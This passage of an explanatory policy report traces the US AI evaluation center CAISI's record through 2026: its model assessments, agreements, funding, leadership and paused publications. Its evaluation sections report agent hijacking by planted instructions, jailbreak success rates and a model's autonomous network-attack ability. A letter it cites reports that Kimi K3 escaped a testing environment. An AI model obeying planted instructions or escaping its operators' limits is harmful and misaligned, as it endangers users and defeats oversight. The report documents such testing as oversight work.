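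The other disagreement is whether voluntary testing is enough. The optimists' best argument comes from Mowshowitz, who says that, at present, "security is capability", because customers can't use a system they can't rely on, so developers have their own reasons to invest in safety. This argument is strongest for faults that would put customers off, and weaker for a model that serves its customers well but also helps a stranger build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

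Mowshowitz was not fully satisfied. He asked how the government would make sure it tested models before their release and what it would do if it found something, and the plan does not address either question.

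## What CAISI has done since, and with what means

The center's record since July 2025 partly answers both of Mowshowitz's questions. CAISI has tested unreleased models because their developers agreed to it. Officials outside CAISI made the administration's June 2026 decision to restrict access to two models, and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on it. Most of what the center has published about particular models concerns Chinese ones.

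### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, ten weeks after the plan came out, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and presented it as a response to the plan. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

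The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The differences in security were much larger. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals, and the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

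Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results support a warning to businesses that build agents on DeepSeek's models, but other findings need more context. For example, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the shares as 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models, so the ratio compares fairly small numbers.

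The finding that DeepSeek's models cost more rests on a comparison with one American model, GPT-5-mini, which performed about as well for 35% less. Benchmark scores also depend on how evaluators set up the test. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI's researchers noticed that developers' own software engineering scores tended to be higher than the ones CAISI measured. They attributed the gap to chance and to differences in tools and computing budgets, among other things.

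The earlier result on cost did not hold for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) found cheaper than the closest American match on five of seven benchmarks. The center published this even though it undercut Lutnick's message, which suggests that its scientists could still report unwelcome results in May 2026.

### Later assessments

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. In July it published assessments of two other Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

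CAISI used DeepSeek V4 Pro to estimate how far China was behind. It borrowed a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The method assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models.

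In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 performed close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it appeared to match American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some unpublished ones. The estimate helps a government track how Chinese models compare with American ones, but it is little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

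CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives more attention to misuse. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security. It also pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. The White House had left this objection to open-weight models out of the plan.

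The center tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model available to download, and neither had the power to delay the release.

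In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. The July assessment had tested for misuse, measuring how well the model attacked a target when told to, but had not tested whether the model would stay within the limits its operators set.

### Agreements and unpublished tests

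In early May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST announced that CAISI had also renegotiated its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the plan. The renegotiation is the most direct evidence that the plan affected CAISI's dealings with developers, although NIST didn't specify in the announcement which terms changed. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website without giving a reason, according to Transformer.

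CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, reports the count without breaking it down by developer, subject or date, and the count may include tests from the Biden years. CAISI has published few of the results. The count shows that the center is active and that companies give it access, but outsiders can't tell how often CAISI found a dangerous ability, whether the developer then fixed the problem, or whether any company released a model against CAISI's advice.

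The only public example of a fix came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after tests by CAISI and the UK institute. CAISI (2025) said the plan gave it this task, but added that it had been helping developers in this way for the past year, so the work had begun under Biden.

The May agreements persuaded some journalists that the administration had changed course. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them part of a "sharp change" from rapid innovation without guardrails. Goldman, writing in Fortune, thought the administration was about to adopt many of the policies it had condemned under Biden. The main cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, told Fox Business that the administration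 was considering a process under which developers would release a future model only after it had been "proven safe", like a new drug.

Hassett's language was new, but less changed at CAISI, which, as Axios acknowledged, had been testing models under voluntary agreements continuously since 2024. Goldman also observed that officials were talking about immediate national security threats rather than existential dangers. The administration was taking "safety" more seriously in the narrow sense that the plan had already covered.

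### When publication stopped

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, which Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, described in a letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The order told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biden had also given classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency. But the plan had put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and less than a year later Trump gave a central part of that work to other agencies.

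On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026) cites the Journal's report in his letter, and on 30 June he asked the White House to let the center publish again.

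Yet CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. NIST also lists an item about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. Either the administration relaxed the pause after about five weeks, or the pause never applied to Chinese models. All the evaluations of particular models that NIST lists from the CAISI period focus on Chinese developers' models and include American models only for comparison.

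Khanna's complaint of 13 August was narrower: CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the plan had told it to study. The change seems to have come before Trump's June order. An evaluation that CAISI (2025) released in December still included censorship results, but the May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capabilities and cost. The plan asked for publication only "as appropriate", so the center could drop the findings from its reports without departing from the plan.

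The center has continued to publish guidance, but NIST lists no assessments of models after the GLM-5.3 item. In November the Associated Press (AP) reported that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That may be accurate for model assessments since the GLM-5.3 item, but it is too broad for the whole period since June.

### Tasks without a public result

For *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), researchers at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked the status of all 103 of the plan's recommendations as of 27 August 2026. They counted seven with a completed public output, 54 partly carried out and nine in progress. They could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Model evaluation was one of the areas with more progress, but they found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy AI systems or protect critical infrastructure.

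The review does not score CAISI's 16 tasks separately, though several have produced some output. CAISI circulated draft guidance for evaluators, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and has an agreement with the General Services Administration to help evaluate AI systems that agencies buy. NIST has published a first draft on the security of AI data centers.

NIST's list of CAISI's output includes no hackathon, no center for sharing information on AI threats and no joint research with DARPA on interpretability and control. The research matters most of the three because it is the most closely related to loss of control. DARPA leads it and may have results of its own, but CAISI's contribution is not visible.

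A lack of money may explain some of these gaps. IFP estimated that a center with $26 million a year could run basic evaluations but not work with DARPA or organize hackathons. CAISI has had much less.

### Money and the bill in Congress

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because only some include a loan. FedScoop reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. IFP adds half the loan to the appropriation and arrives at about $15 million a year.

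Comparisons with the UK institute differ because they use different figures for CAISI's budget. AP used the $10 million figure and put the UK institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer used $15 million and put it at almost six times. Both imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer adds that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

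IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work the plan gives it on preparing for advanced AI. IFP campaigns for a larger center, so its estimate may be on the high side, but its assumptions are public. One is that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

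The administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year, and Kratsios told the House in July 2026 that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

A month earlier, the House science committee had unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, less than the administration had requested for the first of those years. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Transformer's sources attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the new funding at $20 million.

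The bill would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the center. It also calls for a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more powers. In the meantime, Transformer pointed out, neither federal officials nor AI companies would have any legal duty to listen to it.

### Directors and decisions

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Unnamed officials gave reporters a different explanation, saying they had not been told of the appointment.

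Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, succeeded Burns but resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes a Commerce official as saying that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

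In June the administration used export controls to stop people outside the United States, and foreigners inside it, from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Wilson Center's researchers trace the decision to warnings from Anthropic's partners, who had found jailbreaks that got past the company's safeguards. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer described it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

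Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and his staff at CAISI seem to have tested it days before it went offline. But Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence and that the center had been "sidelined". It also noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their latest models credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

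The export controls are good evidence for Transformer's view, because they were the government's response to a frontier model that alarmed it. The missing credits are weaker evidence, since CAISI may report its findings privately. Transformer's own sources said CAISI was testing frontier models as before, and it would reportedly have a "crucial" part in voluntary standards that the White House was preparing. So the administration could become more worried about dangerous models, as Axios and Fortune had reported in May, without giving CAISI much say in what to do about them.

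### A new name and closer ties to the White House

The center became CAISSI in the autumn of 2026 as part of a wider change in terminology. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's general AI page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on 30 September, so the agency was probably using the new term by then.

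The duties listed on the center's NIST page are nearly identical to those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and the examples of demonstrable risks have not changed. The new name is therefore no better evidence that the center's work has changed than the old name was.

NIST's list of guidance includes two recent items under the center's new name. One is a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The other covers preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. Its subject is closer to loss of control than anything on Lutnick's list, because a model that misbehaves during training or testing does so while its developer is supposed to be in charge.

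On 8 November AP reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told AP they feared the White House would alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

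Events in 2026 give both views some support. The center's tests had little influence in June, and direct access to the White House might help its next results reach the people who decide. But the administration had already removed one director and reportedly held back the center's reports, so the critics' fears are reasonable too. More access would also make it harder for outsiders to judge the center's work if its findings stayed inside the government.

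In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. CAISI is an obvious candidate to check their compliance, but when AP published its story, the administration had not said how it would monitor them.
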